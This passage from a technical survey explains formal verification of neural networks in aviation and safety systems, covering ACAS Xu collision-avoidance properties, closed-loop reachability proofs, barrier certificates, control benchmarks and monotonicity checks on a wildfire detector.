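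Nearly all the refutations concern property 2. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the 36 networks in question are all used after an advisory to turn. This bias explains why "clear of conflict" might not come first better than it explains why it can come last, behind even a strong turn in the opposite direction. A developer who wanted to use property 2 as a requirement would have to rewrite it or give a better reason for the exception.

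The counterexample to property 8 was a clearer defect, an input on which the network's output differs from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

### The same queries eight years later

The annual verification competition still uses these networks. Its version has 186 queries because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues left out. In the 2025 edition, α,β-CROWN decided all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. Kaulen and colleagues report the same counts for two other tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum.

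The published list of running times doesn't include property numbers, but the pattern of results closely fits the original order. If the list does follow that order, nnenum proved property 1 for most networks in 1 to 3 seconds each, including about one second of start-up, though a couple took a minute. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof. For property 6, the time fell from 50 hours to under 5 seconds. Nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, which explains some of the speedup, but hardware alone could not account for a factor of tens of thousands.

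Property 7, which Reluplex left open when it timed out in 2017, is false on the same reading. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds, nearly all of it start-up time, and nnenum found one in 33 seconds. So the prototype can advise a strong turn when the aircraft still have 100 seconds of vertical separation left.

The extra queries also produce refutations that should not be read as defects. Properties 3 and 4 appear to fail on exactly the three networks that the original study excluded. Those networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another 60 seconds. In that situation, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice even with an intruder straight ahead.

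Agreement between three separately written tools gives some extra assurance, because a single tool can be wrong. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. SobolBox, the entrant that samples inputs instead of proving results, reported one false ACAS Xu property as true, even though the network has only five inputs.

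### What the ten properties leave out

The properties cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 4 requires ψ to be exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a thousandth of a radian. Property 6 covers only faraway intruders flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction, though its description seems to include any faraway intruder. Property 1 applies only when the unmanned aircraft is flying faster than sound travels at sea level.

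By volume, the region for property 3 is about one part in 40 million of the full input range in property 7. Volume is a crude measure, since a head-on encounter at 1,500 feet matters far more than most other encounters in that range. But property 3 also leaves out some head-on encounters at that distance. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is as nearly head-on as one at 3.12, but the region includes only the second.

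The network's lowest score is also not quite the system's advice. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder, weights each by how likely it is, and adds up the scores. Suppose that the intruder is almost straight ahead and is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The network might give these scores, with the lowest again the best and the two advisories not shown scoring worse:

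| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Intruder slightly right | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

"Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory in either position, so the network satisfies the output condition of property 3 in both. But it is the best on average, so the system would advise it. The numbers are invented and nothing suggests that the prototypes behave this way, but the proof does not exclude it. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 avoid this problem as long as all the possible positions lie in the region that the proof covers and use the same network, because an advisory that has the lowest score in every position also has the lowest average.

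Other steps come between the scores and the advice. Julian and colleagues describe penalties that the system adds to the scores, for instance to discourage it from ending a strong turn too early. It also combines the scores for each intruder when several are nearby. A verifier could include a fixed penalty in a query fairly easily. One adjustment is harder to include because it depends on how close the aircraft would pass on straight paths, and the formula for that distance contains cosines and a division.

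The ten properties do not establish that the networks agree with the table everywhere, and property 8 shows that at least one network does not. They also do not establish that following the advice avoids a collision, which would take a closed-loop proof.

### Comparing the network with the table, region by region

An earlier study, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, addressed the first question for one slice of ACAS Xu, with τ fixed at 0, the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. The table's grid values divide the range of the remaining inputs, the distance and the two angles, into 304,000 boxes. For each box, the study used a verifier to work out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside, and compared them with the table's. It first ran DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, then used two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the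 boxes DeepPoly could not decide.

The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4 and 95.8 percent. If these percentages refer to boxes, roughly 13,000 to 14,000 boxes remained unconfirmed for just one value of τ and one pair of speeds. For those boxes, the design stores the table's entries and uses them instead of the network.

Some disagreement between the network and the table is hard to avoid because the table's advice jumps from one grid point to the next, while the network's scores change continuously. The line where the network's advice switches from left to right can therefore run through the middle of a box.

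Christensen and colleagues make the comparison at individual grid points instead. They use two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents, and check every point of each grid. Their best networks match at least 97 percent of the table entries. This kind of check normally doesn't cover inputs between the points. But if the aircraft rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, the network never receives any other input, and checking every point amounts to a proof. However, rounding gives up the network's continuous interpolation between points, which Julian and colleagues credit for some of the cases where the network does better than the table.

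The use of the table as the standard is open to dispute. Christensen and colleagues treat it as the formal specification, so every disagreement is an error to correct. That makes sense for certification, because any evidence that already supports the table also applies to a network that always agrees with it. But Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which the network avoided a near collision by departing from the table. In one it raised the alarm seven seconds earlier, and in the other it turned the opposite way. Two selected examples are weak evidence of average performance, but they show that a disagreement need not be a mistake. A network that agreed perfectly with the table would also reproduce its failures, which amount to roughly 1.5 near collisions in every 10,000 simulated encounters.

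### A poor guide to image networks

ACAS Xu is nearly ideal for verification because it has only five inputs, each a physical quantity with known limits, and a table that gives a reference answer for every grid point. A network that reads camera images has thousands of inputs and no such table.

In the 2025 competition, a tool's success on the ACAS Xu networks predicted little about its success on an image classifier. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, decided 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries but only 5 of the 200 about the TinyImageNet classifier. PyRAT decided 185 and 103. Even allowing for the easy queries missing from the image benchmark, the ACAS Xu scores would be almost no help in choosing a verifier for a landing camera, because five of the seven tools decided at least 98 percent of the ACAS Xu queries.

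## Collision avoidance and flight control: checking the whole encounter

A correct advisory can come too late to help. For example, property 3 of the ACAS Xu prototypes forbids "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is close ahead and approaching. The aircraft are then at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The network can therefore satisfy property 3 in an encounter that still ends in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

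Whether an aircraft avoids a collision depends on the advice it receives over the preceding minute or two and how it responds. The annual verifier competition doesn't check this, as Ladner and colleagues kept the same 186 open-loop ACAS Xu queries for 2026. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks".

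### Moving a set of states forward

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible situations through time:

1. Start with the set X₀ of all states in which an encounter can begin.
2. Bound the outputs that the network can give anywhere in the current set.
3. Move the set through the equations of motion for one control period, allowing every one of those outputs.
4. If the new set overlaps the unsafe set, stop without a proof. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new set.

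In symbols, the update is

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, N(X_t)),

where N(X_t) is the range of network outputs and F returns a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in next. The sets may be too large but never too small, so if none of them touches the unsafe set, the real system doesn't either.

The trouble is that the excess grows. Suppose that x is an aircraft's offset from its track, the next offset is x + u, and the network computes u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which is simply −x/2. Each step halves the offset. Let x start between 1 and 2, and let anything at or below −1 be unsafe. Interval arithmetic gives:

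| Step | True range of x | Bound on u in this step | Computed range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | – | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 0 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −0.75 to 0.375 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. After three steps the computed range reaches the unsafe region, although the real offset never drops below zero. As with a single query, interval arithmetic doesn't account for the link between x and u.

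Bound propagation keeps that link and removes the excess in this example. Splitting the starting set reduces the excess. If the starting range is split at 1.5, the first step gives a range of 0.25 to 1.25 instead of 0 to 1.5.

### Two simplified systems proved safe

Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed the simplified climb and turn advisers VCAS and HCAS, which they call VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divided the state space into small boxes, called cells, and used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell. At each step, the new set of reachable cells contains every cell that an aircraft could enter within one second from any cell in the previous set, under any advisory possible in the starting cell.

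VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The analysis used 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries, which took 5.5 processor-hours. It started 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and at every step it added the possibility of an intruder appearing from far above or below. It found no reachable near collision. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. Every later step would give the same set, so the proof covers all future time.

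Verifying HorizontalCAS took much more computation, with 40 networks, 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours. The reachable set converged after 115 seconds, with the two aircraft always at least 1,046 feet apart. This proof covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer also had to change the networks' inputs from distance and angle to x and y coordinates, because the motion in polar form gave overly loose bounds.

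When they made the two speeds equal, the proof failed. They attribute this to over-approximation, which let the intruder get closer than it physically could. But they point out that no such proof is possible when the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the aircraft it is chasing.

### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, turned to the larger ACAS Xu prototype and its full range of speeds. They reversed the direction of the search:

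1. Divide all near-collision states into small pieces, and pair each piece with a possible last advisory.
2. Undo one second of flight under that advisory. The turn rate is constant during the second, so this step is an exact linear calculation.
3. Keep only the parts of the resulting region where the network would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until nothing remains, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

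If nothing remains, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

Step 3 needs no verifier because Bak and Tran analyse a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. As in Christensen and colleagues' check, they can run the network on every grid point. The method works for any network that can be run and has few inputs, whatever its size or activation functions.

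The first partition divided position into steps of 500 feet, speed into steps of 100 feet per second and heading into steps of 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 pieces for position, 11 and 12 for the two speeds, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or still converging vertically, which multiply to 1,267,200 combinations. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, and they still ended in near collisions.

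In one encounter, a slow aircraft gets a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but it can't get out of the way in time. A longer alerting range might fix this. The system's advice is harder to justify in the second encounter, where the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turns it back. In the third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. The change comes as the intruder's relative angle passes from −π to π, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

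These results are consistent with the open-loop proofs. Each proof covers one decision in one region, so an encounter of a hundred decisions can go wrong even if every proven property holds.

Random simulation under the same ideal conditions would have revealed part of the problem. In encounters at equal altitude, about 17 of every 1.5 million runs ended in a near collision. But in 150 million runs, the aircraft never flew faster than 453 feet per second in an unsafe encounter, whereas the backward search found an unsafe encounter at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were still converging vertically, only about seven in 150 million runs were unsafe.

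Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. It has three limitations:

- Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. Airliners cruise more slowly.
- The proof covers only the system with rounding. The original networks could still fail in the same speed range.
- The analysis looks for near collisions once per second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran chose this to simplify the presentation and mention standard methods for covering the time in between.

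For comparison with HorizontalCAS, they also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. The backward method proved that case in 61 seconds, using roughly two processor-hours at most, even though the networks were larger. The two results aren't equivalent, because Julian and Kochenderfer's proof needs no rounding.

### Certificates that hold for all time

A second approach avoids following the system step by step. It looks for a function of the state, a certificate, whose properties rule out failure at any time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a barrier function B:

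- B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, ∇B(x)·f(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the rate of change of the state under the network's control, ∇B(x)·f(x) is the resulting rate of change of B, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition allows B to decrease while it is positive, but not below zero. A system that starts with B at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

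If the network in the offset example sets the rate of change instead, so that dx/dt = −x/2, the function B(x) = x works. It is positive between 1 and 2 and negative at or below −1, and with α(B) = B the third condition becomes −x/2 + x ≥ 0, which is true for every x ≥ 0. This proves that an offset starting between 1 and 2 never reaches −1, which could not be proved with intervals for even three steps.

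A Lyapunov function V instead proves that the system settles at a chosen state. V must be zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path. In the example, the absolute value of x, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), meets these conditions.

That function is itself a small neural network, and training a network to serve as V is now common. A verifier must then check it everywhere, since training only enforces the conditions at sampled points. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into regions in which V is linear. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners of each region is enough to show that V is positive. Branch and bound then checks that V decreases. In the paper's introductory example, the system has two state variables, and V has eight neurons and splits the space into 16 regions. The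 check found violations in ten of these regions, and the violations are used as counterexamples in further training.

This example is tiny, and it shows a refuted candidate rather than a finished proof. But Yarbrough and colleagues report proofs for systems that other leading verifiers could not handle, and they list regions over 150 times faster than competing tools. Their method also requires smooth dynamics, which are possible with a controller that uses tanh activations but generally not with a ReLU controller, and not with a collision adviser that switches between fixed turn rates.

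The computation needed for verification rises steeply with the number of state variables. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a plain grid with 100 points per variable, which has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. They propose checking the certificate during operation, only in the region that the system is about to enter.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead splits verification into two steps. First, a proof in a logic for continuous motion establishes which control actions keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of these actions, which is an open-loop query. This avoids propagating sets of states through the equations of motion, but someone must first find the right condition on the actions.

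### Spacecraft docking and other flight control benchmarks

A separate annual competition covers closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, whose networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows four of the aerospace benchmarks. It omits the fourth tool, immrax, which models the network as acting continuously rather than at fixed intervals and so analyses a different system.

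| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Keep position and angles within limits for 2 s | Refuted, 7 s | Refuted, 6 s | Refuted, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach a set altitude and hold it, within 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Unresolved |
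| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unresolved | No result | Unresolved |

The docking controller is the only one of the four trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulator. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this limit, but the sets that CORA computes grow too large over time to prove it. JuliaReach produced a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved.

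Sasaki and colleagues attribute the incomplete proof to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting set also leaves little margin. At the corner closest to the limit, the spacecraft can start at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so an error of 0.008 in the computed speed would prevent a proof. Halving the velocities increases this margin almost thirtyfold. Even a complete proof would cover only the first 40 seconds of an approach that takes at least four minutes.

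Controllers trained with reinforcement learning can be formally verified. The competition includes a robot navigation task with two such controllers, one trained on single states and the other on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

Other docking results are more positive, though each concerns an easier problem or a different controller:

- *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof that a two-dimensional docking network always docks eventually, from anywhere in a bounded region, and never hits the other spacecraft too fast. It also notes that current methods are limited to few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.
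- *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the competition's equations of motion but replaces the controller with a conventional linear one, to which a network adds a bounded correction.
- *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses a quadratic Lyapunov function and generates proofs that the proof assistant Lean checks. These include a bound on docking time, based on the fact that V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. If the factor were 0.9 and V had to fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting value, 88 steps would be enough. The docking model puts no limit on thrust, so the bound may not hold for a spacecraft whose engines can't deliver what the controller demands.

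The competition's VerticalCAS benchmark shows why a refutation also needs careful reading. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the descending aircraft, and the requirement is that they stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The tools refute this requirement for descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, even the hardest climb the model allows leaves a gap of 99.5 feet after two seconds, so no network could meet the requirement. The two aircraft are still more than 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation at that point, so the violation isn't a near collision.

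### Pilots, sensors and intruders

Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions strengthen their refutation, because noise or a slow pilot can't have caused the near collisions they found. But they weaken the proof for fast aircraft, which covers only conditions that no real flight meets.

Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed several of these assumptions to see when their proofs would fail. VerticalCAS stayed safe when they widened the range of vertical accelerations by up to 5 feet per second squared in each direction. At 5, the smallest separation at the critical moment was 101 feet, one foot above the limit, and at 6 the proof failed. For HorizontalCAS, the proof failed for the original networks with even a slight variation in turn rates. Networks retrained to alert more readily could tolerate a variation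 of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also gave more alerts.

The score table behind HorizontalCAS assumes that a strong turn is between 2 and 4 degrees per second, but the proof covers only turns between 3.3 and 3.7. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pilot who turns at 3 degrees per second, the middle of the table's range.

Pilot delay caused a different kind of failure. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) models it by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the last few seconds. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following older advice and climbs above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. With a three-second delay, near collisions became reachable in VerticalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof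 by adding a rule outside the network to prevent a second reversal.

Julian and Kochenderfer did not manage to do the same for sensor error. With position errors of up to 5 percent in HorizontalCAS, the network queries took about a hundred times as long, and many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. The system could then keep reversing its turn advice until the aircraft met. They suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or adding another rule against them, but they do not report a proof with either change.

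| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS | ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to advice | Within 5 ft/s² of nominal: proved | Within 0.2°/s of nominal: proved after retraining | Assumed exact |
| Pilot delay | Three seconds: proved with an added rule | Assumed away | Assumed away |
| Sensor error | Assumed away | Up to 5%: not proved | Assumed away |
| Intruder | Level flight | Turns up to 0.2°/s, always slower | Straight, constant speed |

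The proofs are also less general than the table suggests, because Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed these assumptions separately. For example, they tested the three-second delay with nominal accelerations, so no proof covers a pilot who responds both late and too gently.

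## Wildfire detection: does a stronger fire ever score lower?

Unlike collision advisers and flight controllers, which take in a handful of physical quantities, a wildfire detector takes in images, and nobody can write down exactly which images contain a fire. In the veriFIRE project, engineers at Elbit Systems and researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem looked for a useful property that doesn't need such a definition. They decided that the detector's score should not fall when a fire in a given scene becomes stronger. Refaeli and colleagues checked this property for 2,011 scenes and found that it fails in 877.

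### From infrared frames to an alarm

The aircraft, which can be anything from a small drone to a large manned plane, carries several infrared sensors that point in different directions. Their images go through three steps:

1. A first network compares each image with earlier images of the same background and cuts out areas where something suspicious has changed.
2. A second network takes in one of these cut-outs, or crops. A crop measures 25 by 25 pixels and comes from two frames, an earlier one without a fire and the current one with the suspected fire. Software lines up the two frames beforehand.
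3. The second network puts out a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

The team sets the threshold τ by running the detector on recorded flights without fires and choosing a value that keeps false alarms to a required rate. A high threshold makes it harder to catch a fire early, when it takes up less than one pixel and is only slightly stronger than the clutter and sensor noise around it.

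The verification work covers only the second network, which has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Its 92,481 parameters are few for an image network, but its first layer alone outputs 33,856 values, over a hundred times the number of ReLUs in an ACAS Xu prototype.

The 2026 paper is inconsistent about whether the system is in use. Its introduction says Elbit is "currently" considering the system for aerial vehicles, but a later passage calls the networks "already integrated and deployed". The introduction may be out of date, since it repeats a sentence from the 2022 paper almost word for word. Elbit's marketing doesn't settle the question, because *Bringing Order to Wildfire Chaos with "FireShield"* describes a wildfire product that sends out aircraft with thermal cameras but doesn't mention these networks.

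### Planting a fire in a recorded background

Elbit trains and tests the detector with a simulator that adds artificial fires to real infrared recordings, a process called planting. One collection holds pairs of successive frames without fires, and another holds fire signals without a background. The simulator multiplies a signal t by an intensity s and adds it, pixel by pixel, to the second frame only:

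planted crop = (b₁, b₂ + s·t),

where b₁ and b₂ are the two background frames.

Simple addition is an approximation, which Amir and colleagues justify by the small size of an early fire. They report that the method is common practice and acceptable to Elbit's clients. The approximation fits a growing fire less well, because a real fire eventually spreads over more pixels, whereas a larger s only brightens the same pixels.

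The planted fire also always begins in the second frame, whereas in flight a fire may already be faintly visible in the first. A separate preprocessing step compensates for this, but the queries don't include it.

### Why the property is a comparison

Planting gives a formula for some images that contain a fire, because b₂ + s·t contains one by construction. A requirement that planted fires raise an alarm must still set a minimum intensity, and the right minimum depends on the background. Without a minimum, every fire would have to score above τ, however faint it was. Because the score changes continuously with the image, the background without any fire would then score at least τ too, and the detector would always be on the verge of an alarm.

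Most verification tools focus on robustness to small perturbations, which is easy to specify. Amir and colleagues found that potential clients had little interest in this kind of robustness. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that an early fire is itself a small perturbation of a few pixels. A detector that ignored every small change to a fire-free image crop would miss those fires.

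Clients did want a detected fire to stay detected as it grows, and Amir and colleagues turned this into a definition. A network f is locally consistent for a signal t and a background b if, for every pair of intensities s₁ ≥ s₂,

f(b + s₁·t) ≥ f(b + s₂·t).

Here and below, t is zero throughout the first frame. The network is globally consistent if this holds for all signals and backgrounds, of which there may be infinitely many.

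Amir and colleagues conclude that, for each scene, a consistent detector is reliable above some fire strength. This is true only if the score exceeds τ at some strength. Once it does, the alarm stays on as the fire grows, by the definition of consistency.

### One number in place of 1,250

In 2026, Refaeli and colleagues checked a narrower form of local consistency:

f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s in [1, 2].

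It compares each stronger fire with the starting intensity, s = 1, and stops at twice that intensity.

A crop contains 1,250 numbers, 625 from each frame. If the verifier had a separate range for each pixel, from its value at s = 1 to its value at s = 2, it could return a counterexample that planting never produces, such as an image in which one pixel of the fire doubles in strength and its neighbour stays the same.

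Refaeli and colleagues avoid this by adding a layer in front of the detector. It takes in s and puts out the planted crop. Suppose that each frame has three pixels instead of 625, that both background frames read 10, 12 and 11, and that the fire adds 0, 4 and 1. The new layer computes

(10, 12, 11, 10, 12 + 4s, 11 + s).

This is an ordinary linear layer whose weights are the fire signal, with zeros for the first frame, and whose biases are the background. The combined network has a single input, and each value of that input corresponds to exactly one planted crop. The team calculates the score at s = 1 in advance by running the network once, so the property becomes a constant lower bound on the output. Any verifier that supports the detector's operations can process the query.

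The two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1, so the property file must not count equality as a violation. Refaeli and colleagues don't report whether their files also allow a tiny shortfall. Without such an allowance, a rounding error near s = 1 could count as a drop in score.

### What the verifier found

Refaeli and colleagues ran one query for each of 2,011 pairs of a background and a signal, using α,β-CROWN with one processor per query.

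| Outcome | Queries | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 56.4% | 237 s |
| Refuted | 877 | 43.6% | 212 s |
| Unresolved | 0 | – | – |
| All | 2,011 | 100% | 226 s |

Every query finished within five minutes, and the whole set took about 126 processor-hours. Having only one input makes this possible, much as having only two did for the very large networks in the 2025 competition.

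The refuted queries took nearly as long as the proved ones, which is surprising because only the fire's intensity varies in each search. A single processor should be able to run a network of this size at a thousand intensities in about a second. A developer who sampled intensities this way first would probably find many of the violations almost immediately, and could then use the verifier only for scenes where sampling finds none.

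### Proved cases can lose the alarm, and refuted cases can keep it

The 2026 property can hold even if a detector's score falls as a fire gets stronger, as the function g from the explanation of verifiers shows. On the range from 1 to 2, g(s) rises from 1 to 1.5 at s = 1.5 and then falls back to 1. It never drops below its starting value, so a verifier proves g(s) ≥ g(1). If g is a detector's score and the alarm threshold τ is 1.2, the fire raises an alarm at intensity 1.5 but not at intensity 2, which is what the clients wanted to rule out.

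The table adds three invented detectors with the same threshold. Their scores change in a straight line between the values shown.

| Score at s = 1 | at s = 1.5 | at s = 2 | Query | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Proved | On at 1.5, off again at 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Proved | Never |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | Refuted | Always on |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Refuted | Off at 1.5 |

A proof does give the clients what they asked for if the fire already raises an alarm at s = 1. Every stronger fire up to s = 2 then scores at least as high, so it raises an alarm too. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,134 proved cases start above τ and so have this guarantee.

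They also don't report how far the score falls in the 877 refuted cases, or whether it ever falls below τ. The refutations could therefore be anything from harmless dips in high scores to hundreds of scenes in which the alarm switches off as the fire grows. A query that is just as easy to write would distinguish these possibilities by requiring each scene that raises an alarm at s = 1 to score above τ for every s up to 2. The project's second property, on sensor blur, does compare the score with τ.

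The original definition is harder to check. It compares two intensities, so the query would need two copies of the network, though still only two inputs, s₁ and s₂.

### Computing the whole curve

With a single input, we can calculate the network's output at every point instead of asking yes-or-no questions about it. ExactLine, an algorithm presented in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019), does this along a line through a network's input space. It divides the line into pieces on which the network is linear, so the outputs at the ends of each piece determine the outputs in between.

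Between s = 1 and s = 2, g has only one break, at s = 1.5, so its values at 1, 1.5 and 2 determine the whole curve. In a deeper network, ExactLine works through the layers in order, splitting the existing pieces wherever another ReLU changes state. The number of pieces can grow quickly with depth, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. On an ACAS Xu network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that their sampled plot had missed inside a "weak left" region.

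ExactLine accepts convolutions, max pooling and batch normalisation, the main operations in the fire detector. Running it on the 2,011 lines would show whether the original two-intensity definition holds on each line, how large each drop in score is, and whether the score crosses τ. Refaeli and colleagues don't report doing this.

In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) also give more than a yes-or-no answer. For a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, they calculate lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. For a fire, the corresponding figure would be the share of the intensity range where the score is below its starting value. For g on the range from 1 to 2.2, that share is one sixth, the part from 2 to 2.2.

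### One background and one signal at a time

Each of the 1,134 proofs covers one line segment in a 1,250-dimensional space. The proof does not extend to the same signal on another background, or to a signal of a different shape on the same background.

For new scenes, the results are therefore only a statistical sample. If the 2,011 pairs were randomly selected from the conditions the detector will meet, the property would fail in roughly 41 to 46 percent of such scenes, with 95 percent confidence. Crops from the same flight can resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. With the verifier, a scene counts as a pass only if all intensities between 1 and 2 pass.

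The 2026 paper defines consistency for every intensity from 1 upwards, but no query goes beyond 2. The property also concerns only the second network, which never receives the area around a stronger fire if the first network doesn't cut it out. Amir and colleagues planned in 2022 to write properties for the rest of the system, but the 2026 results include none for the first network.

### Retraining on the counterexamples

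A failure rate of 44 percent makes the results more useful for finding faults than for assurance. Refaeli and colleagues search the counterexamples for background textures or fire shapes that lower the score, and use these to choose additional training data. They don't report results for a retrained network. Repeating all the queries on one would take a few hours on a few dozen processors.

Training can also target monotonicity directly, commonly by adding a penalty whenever the score falls as the relevant input rises. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this soft monotonicity and point out that the penalty usually acts only at the training samples, so it does not guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) adds a check after training. An optimiser tests whether the network is monotonic, and if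 it is not, training resumes with a stronger penalty until the proof succeeds.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) feeds counterexamples back into training, much as the veriFIRE team does by hand. It also corrects the network's output during use so that the final prediction is always monotone. But this correction runs a logic solver for every prediction, and the solver's running time rises steeply with the size of the network, as Nolte, Kitouni and Williams note in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023). That would be a serious drawback on an aircraft, where the alarm must come in time.

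Another option is to choose an architecture that is quick to verify. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. A lower bound on the network's output is then the first subnetwork's output at the lowest input minus the second's output at the highest. Computing this bound takes about as long as running the network twice.

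The function g already has this form, as ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5). On the range from 1 to 2, the lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0, no better than interval arithmetic. Writing the same function as min(s, 1.5) − ReLU(s − 1.5) raises the bound to 0.5, and splitting the range at 1.5 then proves g(s) ≥ 1. Fingerhut and colleagues train the network to find a tight form of this kind. In their tests on small regression and control problems, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks. They haven't tested the design on images. It makes a fall in the output quicker to detect or rule out, but doesn't prevent one.

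### Networks that cannot break the property

Some network architectures guarantee that a stronger fire never scores lower, whatever data they are trained on. Neither veriFIRE paper reports trying one, though Refaeli and colleagues mention designing the architecture and verification together as future work.

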